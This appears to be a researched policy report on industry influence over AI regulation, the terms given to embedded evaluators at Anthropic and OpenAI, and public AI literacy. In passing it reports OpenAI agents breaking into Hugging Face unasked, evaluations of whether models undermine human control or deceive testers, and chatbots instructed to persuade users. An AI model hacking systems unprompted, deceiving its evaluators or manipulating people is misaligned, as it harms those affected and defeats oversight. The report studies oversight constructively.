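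A company that persuades officials with a sound argument has informed them, so influence alone is not capture. Outsiders can rarely tell whether officials were informed or captured, but they can find out who chose the participants, who set the agenda and who may publish the results.

### Briefings for legislators

In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, with more than 150 guests in all. More than 60 senators attended the first, in September, to hear Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Huang, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers. Senators could submit written questions but could not question the guests directly. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that technology executives could address senators in private without facing hard questions. Hawley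 asked why Congress would take advice from monopolists and shut out the public.

The senators, not the companies, chose the guests and the subjects. Later forums had a broader mix of guests, and the organisers published written statements. In May 2024 the four senators issued a road map that called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI and left most regulatory questions to committees. The AI Now Institute and other groups argued in a "shadow report" that the road map favoured industry. The forums may have made the road map more favourable to industry, but Schumer had said before they began that innovation would be his guiding principle, so the road map is weak evidence that the executives changed his mind.

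Companies have more control over private meetings, such as those Altman held with lawmakers in July 2026. An executive can choose what to emphasise, and legislators may not know enough to notice an omission. Even an honest executive can leave them badly informed. For example, by OpenAI's account, Altman could not have told lawmakers about the Hugging Face breach before 20 July.

Senator Sanders, by contrast, planned his private briefing of 16 September without any company speakers. That prevents companies from framing the discussion, but senators still depend on them indirectly for information, because the best-informed critics often learned what they know from developers. Apollo Research is an independent evaluator whose chief executive has spoken in the Senate about misaligned AI, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes years of joint work with OpenAI. Senators would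 probably learn most from a public hearing where companies and critics answered each other and senators could ask follow-up questions.

### Europe's shared drafting

The EU's AI Act called for a code of practice to explain how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the law. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply. The European Commission invited interested organisations and individuals to help, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024. They included developers, companies that build on other firms' models, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, led the four working groups and wrote the drafts.

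Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that civil society had no comparable opportunity and mostly took part through crowded online meetings and written comments. Separate meetings can be useful because the code's duties fall on the providers, and only they know whether some measures would work in their systems. But nobody with a reason to challenge the providers' claims was there when the chairs heard them.

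Early drafts of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that signatories with the most powerful models would have to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of optional risks. CDT's European office criticised the change, and Reporters Without Borders left the process over the code's neglect of the public's right to reliable information. The final code, published in July 2025, requires these signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

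Developers did not get everything they wanted. Google publicly criticised compulsory outside testing during the drafting, but the final code requires independent evaluations of the most powerful models, with some exceptions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that signatories must make sure qualified evaluators get adequate access, information and time. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

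The record is therefore mixed and doesn't show that the companies captured the process. The Commission published each draft, so outsiders could see that discrimination had moved to the optional list, but not who had asked for the change or what reasons they gave. Minutes of the providers' workshops would have made the dispute much easier to judge.

### What evaluators asked for

Evaluators who work inside a company can see things they wouldn't learn from a briefing or draft. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models, for example whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Testers who receive only a finished model can't check this coverage.

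In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation organisations that includes METR, published a letter with more than 100 signatories, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), set five conditions:

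- Evaluators control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest and take no payment that depends on their findings. Developers don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them.
- Each developer takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy, and only through a process with a time limit.
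- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Several signatories run organisations that would do this work, so they had an interest in asking for it. But the conditions would also constrain those organisations, and people with no evaluation business signed too. The letter is a reasonable standard for judging what the companies then offered.

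### What Anthropic and OpenAI granted

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, announced in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have specialised subjects: Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and Transluce develops ways to test and analyse how models behave.

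| Evaluator | Host | Scope | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff with employee-like access | Its own reports, with no company veto, though Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone could detect it; six people for four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
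| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour | Its own findings, subject to redaction and possible delay |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of selected internal alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

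METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to the letter. In the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) stresses that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. The power to redact is weaker than a veto, but it can still do a lot of damage. For METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, the terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. It did so in the study's opening paragraph, so readers knew from the start how much they had to take on trust.

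OpenAI's offer was narrower than its chief executive's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access. But Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying term. Transluce will examine at least one such model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its testers, it could tell OpenAI's board but not the public.

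Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. That meets the letter's condition on access to the board, but the committee's independence is open to question. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Those directors have duties to both the Foundation's mission and a business that wants to sell shares.

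Access to staff is also limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo explaining that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI keeps a list of employees who may talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation.

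Sydney Von Arx, who founded the Nightingale group, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also complained that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages. This is a serious omission because early warnings of the Hugging Face breach never reached the staff who needed them, and evaluators who can read model transcripts but not staff messages could miss that kind of failure.

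OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. A pilot that ends in January does not provide the employee-like access Altman promised. But a six-week pilot is a sensible way to test security arrangements before opening more systems, and no law forced OpenAI to invite anyone. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, had signed the September letter in a personal capacity. Two months later his organisation accepted terms that fell short of the letter, probably because refusing would have meant getting no access.

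OpenAI can also affect when the public learns of a problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September include time for the company to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often accept such a delay because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. That reason is weaker for a finding that the company's monitoring is poor, since legislators may need to know before the company says it has solved the problem. A fixed deadline would still allow time for repairs without letting a slow one postpone a report indefinitely.

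### Pay, friendships and future work

Most of these evaluators avoid the simplest kind of dependence by refusing payment. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept large amounts of free model use, which it needs for its research. AVERI, another evaluator, took no pay for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research.

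Other evaluators have closer business ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as one of the company's evaluators. Accenture has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, and planned to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude as part of it. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but the partnership seems hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on other significant business. Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Goodfire can be useful in that role, but it is more like a specialist supplier than an auditor.

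Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who rejects predictions that AI will destroy humanity, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that evaluators that refuse fees still have many other ties. The paper traces people moving between evaluators, developers and the charities that fund AI safety. The head of Guidelight, which belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ran the AI programme at a charitable funder. METR's donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic.

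*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1, the Forum's written standard for independent evaluations, overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who receives a generous job offer from the company he is evaluating and also worries that he won't be invited again if his report is harsh. He doesn't show that any evaluator has changed a finding for such reasons, and METR has published several findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, but a standard meant to earn public trust should cover pending job offers.

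Some of the ties between evaluators and developers are social. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants face strict rules about personal relationships with the people they audit. Applying those rules to a field this small might exclude many of the people who understand it, so disclosing the ties and assigning the work to somebody else may be more practical.

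*why ai evaluation regimes are bad* criticises evaluators on different grounds. Its author fears extinction from superintelligence and argues that evaluation, a favourite project of people with that fear, has ended up helping the companies. A developer can point to its evaluators as proof of responsibility and carry on as before. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts part of this point, warning that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. None of the terms described here requires a developer to stop a training run because an evaluator objects.

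### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or with speaking out.

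The three researchers disputed this account and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

A company has to control who shares its secrets, and a researcher with good motives can still break a reasonable rule. Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers OpenAI fired did so, because the company investigated the matter itself and the public can't see the evidence. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, concludes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings show the danger of letting companies police themselves. His criticism of the structure is well founded, since OpenAI was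 both investigator and judge in a dispute about its own safety work, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI fired the researchers for raising concerns.

Whatever OpenAI intended by the dismissals, employees who watched three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that involved METR may say less to the next evaluator. California's SB 53 offers them little reassurance, because its protection doesn't cover reports to independent evaluators. About five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI introduced a list of approved employees. Some staff now know they may speak, but the company chooses whom evaluators hear from. OpenAI could keep its rules on technical secrets and still promise in writing not to punish anyone for discussing safety with an evaluator it has invited in.

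### Lobbying, campaign money and job moves

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The researchers counted how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence:

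| Channel | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures reflect the beliefs of a small group of experts, so they don't measure how often companies succeed. But they suggest that rules on lobbying alone would miss much of the problem, because a company that persuades legislators to spend a year discussing one risk may not need to lobby them about another.

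Companies have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, reported raising $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 campaigns. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Spending on ordinary lobbying is smaller. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each.

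The campaign money shows that the industry is divided, which makes capture by the industry as a whole less likely. But a candidate who favours regulation may now be indebted to one developer, and a candidate who opposes it to another. Anthropic's preferred rules might be good for the public, but legislators should still ask whether those rules would burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. The amounts spent show how much companies want to influence policy, not how much influence they gained. AI decided few votes in November, though a fund can help its candidates with advertisements on other subjects.

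Job moves can spread knowledge and create dependence at the same time. The author notes to the Carnegie report on SB 53 show policy experts going to work for AI companies as well as for the state of California. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, went to the American government's testing institute and then, in September 2026, became a director of the OpenAI Foundation. His appointment gave the board a member with deep knowledge of AI safety. It also showed officials at the institute that a respected career can lead back to a company they test. That prospect can affect how they think about the company even if no one offers them anything.

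### Which safeguards address which dependence

| Safeguard | Dependence on money or jobs | Dependence on information |
|---|---|---|
| No fees, shares or donations from developers | Removes the most direct incentive | No effect |
| A ban on job talks during an evaluation, and a waiting period afterwards | Reduces the value of a favourable report | No effect |
| Several evaluators with different outlooks | Little effect if the company chooses all of them | Helps, if each can publish its disagreements |
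| The right to disclose refusals and redactions | Little effect | Tells readers what is missing, without supplying it |
| Full reports to a public body | Little effect | Gives officials evidence that the company has not selected |
| A legal right of access | Removes the fear of losing the next invitation | Removes the company's power to decide what evaluators see |

OpenAI's protocols already provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. A one-year cooling-off period would be a small burden for most evaluators, though a much longer one might drive away specialists who have few other employers. Briefings and consultations need simpler measures. Legislators can publish a list of whom they met, and officials can publish minutes when they hold separate sessions with companies.

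The hardest dependence to remove is outside evaluators' need for an invitation. Anthropic has compared its METR team to the examiners whom governments place inside banks. But Gyges points out that Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. A developer that expected unfavorable findings could decline to renew an agreement, without needing to redact anything.

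Nuclear regulation offers a more robust model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants and normally moves them after at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. The plants' owners pay most of the commission's costs through compulsory fees, but no plant can choose its inspector or stop paying after a critical report. Legislators could do the same for AI by charging developers a fee and having a public body assign the evaluators. The evaluators would still need a company's staff to help them find their way around its systems, so legislators would also need to protect employees who tell them where to look.

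## Can people without technical training judge frontier AI?

Inspectors with a legal right of access could gather better evidence than developers publish, but most of the legislators, campaigners and voters who act on it would still be unable to repeat the tests. This is true of many other subjects. Jurors weigh forensic evidence they couldn't produce themselves, and voters judge economic policy without being able to run a central bank's models. How much people need to know about AI depends on the decision they have to make.

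### Three kinds of knowledge

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to use AI, judge its output and take part in decisions about it. It includes at least three things that people can learn separately: how to use a model, how a model works, and how to weigh claims about its risks. An office worker may write excellent prompts without knowing how models are trained, and an engineer who understands training may never have read a safety framework. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, adds that a person can know a great deal about AI and still rely on it poorly.

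| | Voter | Campaigner | Legislator or aide |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to use a model | Useful at home and work, little help in choosing a candidate | Useful for office work | Useful for office work and for setting rules on the legislature's own use |
| How a model works | A few basic facts | Enough to avoid mistakes in the group's own subject | Enough to write definitions that cover the right models |
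| How to weigh claims about risk | Enough to decide whom to believe | Essential, because other people will repeat the group's claims | Essential, because witnesses and lobbyists will disagree |

Legislators need less technical knowledge than they may fear. For example, OpenAI's blueprint includes a duty to report incidents with "deployed models", which leaves out research models. A legislator can notice this gap without any mathematics, knowing only that developers run powerful models internally before releasing them and that these models can do damage.

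### Reading one score

Judging a claim about AI often means working out what a percentage measures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy but some AI models had got wrong. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants.

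The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% on a stricter score that requires a model to be right consistently. Both figures are accurate, and a journalist could cite the first to say that AI has mastered simple questions or the second to say that it still can't be trusted with them.

Small error rates add up quickly when a single mistake spoils the result. The strict score of 86% reported by Kelly and colleagues is the estimated chance that a model gives 16 correct answers out of 16, four to each question in a group. If a model were right 97% of the time and its tries were independent, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The leading models did much better than that because they tend to fail the same few questions repeatedly and answer the rest reliably.

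The strict score is also harsh. The researchers asked each question six times, then calculated the chance that four answers drawn from those six would all be correct. If one of the six is wrong, that chance is one in three, so a model that made one mistake in the 24 answers for a group would score 33% for the group. That standard is reasonable for a hospital that wants a model to sort thousands of records overnight unsupervised, but too strict for someone who can notice a wrong answer and ask again.

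The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so the 86% doesn't measure the share of everyday tasks that models do reliably. People also didn't outperform the best models. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper, and 91% of their individual answers were right, even after the researchers had discarded questions that two or more of the four got wrong. Nobody asked those people to answer the same questions repeatedly, so their consistency is unknown.

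A legislator could fairly conclude that the best models are very good at simple questions, but that their answers still need checking when a single error matters. The exam provides no evidence about whether a model would help build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what a benchmark score of 85% means to an everyday user, and recommends simpler summaries of how a system is likely to perform. A summary for the leading models on this exam might say that they got about one in 30 deliberately awkward questions wrong, and often the same ones each time.

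### Why frontier AI is hard to learn about

Facts about particular models go out of date within months. Sixteen of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested came out between late July 2026, when they finished writing their questions, and November, when they published their results. Claude Fable 5.1 had a strict score of 50%, while its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 74%. A course on how to read a score would therefore stay useful longer than a course on what July's models could do, which would already mislead people.

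Most people also judge AI by products that are weaker than the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a strict score of 92%, compared with 26% for the smaller, faster GPT-6 Luna. Settings matter too. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 45% when it could reason at length before answering and 8% when it could not. Someone who tries a free chatbot may be using a small model that does little reasoning. People outside OpenAI could not try the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

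A test of ability doesn't show how a model tends to behave. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the testers told OpenAI's models to take over a simulated network, so their success shows that they can do so when told to, but not how often they would attack a network unasked. The Hugging Face breach is better evidence about tendency, because OpenAI had not told its agents to attack that company. A refusal also doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time in Humanity's First Exam, and those refusals cut its strict score from 67% to 63%.

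Models also have different strengths and weaknesses from people. In November 2026, when AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, leading models still miscounted objects in pictures. People in Kelly and colleagues' study did best on questions about pictures and worst on arithmetic and following rules, while the models did the reverse. A person who can't count the keys on a ring probably can't do advanced mathematics either, but a voter who judges models this way could dismiss a real danger because a chatbot made a silly mistake.

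Experts disagree even when they have seen the same evidence. METR and Anthropic agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but disagreed about why. Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI might threaten humanity's survival, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has long dismissed the idea.

Finally, most of the information comes from people with something to gain. Kelly and colleagues work for Google, and their exam tested several Google models and used another to grade the answers. There is little sign of favouritism, since OpenAI's models took the first two places and a Claude model that rechecked the answers marked wrong flagged only 3% as possibly correct. The exam may even have been biased against Google, because the researchers selected questions using three of Google's models, three of Anthropic's and one of OpenAI's, so it may concentrate on weaknesses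 that Google's and Anthropic's models share.

### Choosing between experts

People who can't check a technical claim can still learn something about the person making it. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what qualifications they have, what interests they have in the answer, and how often they have been right before.

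Some technical arguments are easier to follow than people expect. Readers don't need technical training to understand METR's objection that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Counting how many experts agree is a less reliable way to judge a claim because, as Goldman pointed out, agreement adds little when the experts merely follow one another. Many AI safety specialists share funders, workplaces and friends, so ten signatures on a letter may represent far fewer than ten independent judgements.

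Track records are probably the most neglected of the five. AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did, so its other forecasts of AI progress may also be too low. A legislator could ask every witness what they predicted a year ago and compare the answer with what happened. This helps in judging forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, but it helps much less with the risk that AI escapes human control for good, because nobody has a track record of predicting that.

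### How well people know what they know

Many studies measure AI literacy by asking people how literate they are. A 2024 review by Lintner identified 16 scales, of which 13 relied on self-ratings and three on performance. Researchers have since written more tests with right and wrong answers. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduced one for adults, called AICOS. In *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave Taiwanese teachers both kinds of measure. One self-rating item was "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks." In one test question, teachers had to choose which of four tasks suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new designs for game characters.

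Four studies had the same people rate themselves and take a test, and their self-ratings barely correlated with their test scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that self-ratings predict test scores perfectly, and 0 would mean that they don't predict them at all.

| People tested | Number | Correlation between self-rating and test |
|---|---|---|
| German-speaking adults, earlier test | 120 | 0.21 |
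| German-speaking adults, full AICOS | 514 | 0.04 |
| German-speaking adults, 12-question AICOS | 2,131 | 0.05 |
| Taiwanese teachers | 288 | 0.07 to 0.24, depending on which skills are compared |

Verí pooled the three German-language studies and found a correlation of 0.055 between self-ratings and test scores, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.047 to 0.156. Self-ratings would therefore account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. The exact figure is unreliable because all three studies came from one research programme, and the largest reported a correlation and a significance level that are inconsistent with each other. The teachers' results come from a different team and support the same conclusion.

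Some teachers overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves. Zhang and colleagues sorted the teachers into six groups, including one of 43 teachers who rated themselves highly but scored poorly and one of 59 who rated themselves low but scored about average. Of the 186 teachers with some prior AI literacy training, 75 were in a group that rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below. Training may raise confidence faster than knowledge, although teachers who sought training may have already differed from the others.

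Opinion polls that rely on people's own ratings of their AI knowledge have the same weakness. In Quinnipiac's March poll, both worry and excitement rose with how much people said they knew about AI, but this pattern may reflect their confidence as much as their knowledge.

Even the better tests ask mainly about how to use AI, how it works and its ethics, which leaves out much of what public debate requires. A high score wouldn't prove that someone can judge a developer's safety report. Verí also found no validated test of the full set of skills needed to supervise an AI agent, such as limiting its permissions and checking that it did what it reports.

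### What training achieves

Training reliably makes people feel more literate. *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* reports that 139 students' average self-rating rose from 3.57 to 4.23 after a course, a large effect. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) randomly assigned 274 people either to act out the training of a language model or to do a comparison activity, and the role-players then reported higher AI literacy (55.2 points against 51.4). Self-ratings can be a poor guide to test scores, so neither result is strong evidence that people learned much. Research on health workers has a similar problem. Nineteen of the 27 studies in *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* measured learners' reactions, such as satisfaction, and only eight of the 27 were of high quality.

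The best evidence that a lesson can change how people respond to AI comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences warning that companies or others can prompt a model to persuade, and that it may present information selectively. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect on their views by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which way the chatbot would argue added no significant protection.

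The reduction is large in relative terms, but the views of people who saw no warning had shifted by only about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers measured attitudes straight after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the protection lasts. Still, the warning took seconds to read and did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. It gave people a reason to question a speaker's motives without teaching them how models work, and questioning motives is also part of weighing claims about risk.

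Other attempts have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which a short AI literacy lesson did not stop people from relying on wrong advice from ChatGPT.

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) concludes that literacy better matches people's trust to what a system can do, rather than simply raising it, so companies that hope education will make the public trust AI may be disappointed. In one study it cites, general digital literacy increased trust in medical AI, while AI literacy reduced it. People with moderate AI literacy were best at judging how much to trust AI, while very heavy users sometimes relied on it too much.

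### Europe's duty to train staff

The European Union made AI literacy a legal duty in February 2025 and weakened it 18 months later. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. They had to do this "to their best extent" (quoted in Data Protection Report, 2025). The Act did not define a sufficient level, and Cabral (2025) noted that it set no fine for falling short. National authorities were due to start enforcing the duty on 3 August 2026, according to the law firm Covington.

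The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the wording of the AI literacy duty when it took effect on 27 July. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Commission and the member states must help them, partly by publishing practical examples. The regulation's stated reasons for the change are the burden on smaller companies and the difficulty of imposing one strict duty on every kind of organisation.

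An earlier draft in a Council of the EU document would have gone further, leaving governments only to encourage training. The final text keeps a binding duty but removes the target. An employer could probably comply by running a course that taught people little. But a strict target would have required a good way to measure literacy, and existing tests don't cover everything employees need. The European Commission has collected examples of more than 40 training programmes, and could do more good by finding out which of them change what people do.

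Article 4 covers people who operate AI for an organisation, so it does nothing for most voters. It was never meant to prepare citizens to judge frontier AI. It probably does apply to a parliament that gives its staff a chatbot.

### Legislators who use chatbots

American state legislators have adopted chatbots quickly and with few rules. Zane Irwin (2026) interviewed members of both parties for *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse*. Some used chatbots to summarise bills before a vote, get background on unfamiliar subjects or find similar laws in other states. They had reason to want help, since the Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days in February. One member, Sean Willcott, said at a committee meeting on AI that he had used AI to help write his remarks.

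Legislators can learn something about AI by using a chatbot. Nick Hoheisel found that chatbots gave him invented information, especially about court cases, and he now urges colleagues to "double and triple check their work". He may remember that better than anything he would have heard in a briefing. But summarising bills with a commercial chatbot teaches a legislator about the product's answers, not about how an agent behaves with its safeguards off or whether a developer would notice if the agent escaped.

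Legislators who use AI may still be unsure what to do about it. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* describes an anonymous poll that 40 Ohio legislators answered. Most used AI in their work, but 38% were undecided about whether government should use more of it. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to be in charge of regulation, compared with 28% of Republicans. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so small differences between them mean nothing. Undecided members weren't necessarily ignorant about AI, but nothing in the poll suggests that using it had settled members' views on policy.

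Regular help from a chatbot may not build a person's own judgement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, a 2025 study, found that people judged claims more accurately with a chatbot's help, but their accuracy without it declined over four weeks. Legislators who read only a chatbot's summaries might likewise become less able to spot a missing exception in a bill. Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Kansas Democrat, avoids this risk by reading testimony herself, and notes that the legislature already employs staff to write summaries.

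A legislator who asks ChatGPT to summarise a bill that would regulate OpenAI is relying on a product whose maker has a stake in the bill. There is no evidence that any developer has slanted such summaries, but Orchinik and Rand's experiments give reason to check them against the bill itself.

Laura Davis, who co-founded an AI start-up, argues in *Every bill will be an AI bill. Why isn't America fluent?* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that legislators without AI fluency can't tell when a lobbyist misdescribes a system or a vendor exaggerates what it can do. The danger is real, but her advice to use the tools and pay for the premium versions only partly addresses it, and she has an obvious commercial interest in giving that advice. A legislator would catch more misleading claims by asking who ran a test, how many tries the model had, and what a witness predicted last year. Legislatures can also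 employ advisers to ask such questions.

### Whose responsibility it is

AI literacy programmes can shift responsibility from the companies that build AI to the people who use it. If a chatbot's false answer leads to a bad decision, the company can say that a literate user would have checked it. Lund and Teel (2026) make a related criticism in *AI Literacy*, that most programmes teach people to be careful consumers of AI but not how to influence it. They examined four frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. All four concentrated on using AI well, checking its output and behaving responsibly, and none dealt substantially with how people can take part in governing it.

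Lund and Teel would keep the practical skills and add two subjects: how training data and companies' decisions shape a model's answers, and how governments regulate AI and citizens can affect the rules. Their criticism of what the frameworks contain is persuasive. They also claim that the institutions behind literacy programmes are typically the ones that build AI, but none of their four examples comes from an AI developer.

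Defenders of practical training can reply that people need protection now, whoever is to blame, and a law may take years. Lund and Teel themselves accept that knowing how to check an answer or protect one's privacy is valuable. Teaching users also need not excuse companies, just as requiring drivers to pass a test does not free car makers from liability for faulty brakes.

This reply works for everyday harms such as false answers, but not for the worst frontier risks. A hospital patient can't use prompting skills to stop an AI agent from shutting down the hospital's network. Only developers, governments and the hospital can reduce that risk, and patients can influence them only as citizens. Governments could also place some of the burden of literacy on companies by requiring chatbots to display a warning like the one Orchinik and Rand tested, and requiring developers to publish the number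 of tries, the settings and the grader alongside every safety score.

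## Can legislatures get technical advice of their own?

In autumn 2026 lobbyists for large AI developers were offering draft bills to members of Congress. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), one draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. To judge that condition, somebody has to know whether a test before release could ever show that such a risk was imminent. If no test could, the government would hardly ever be able to block a model.

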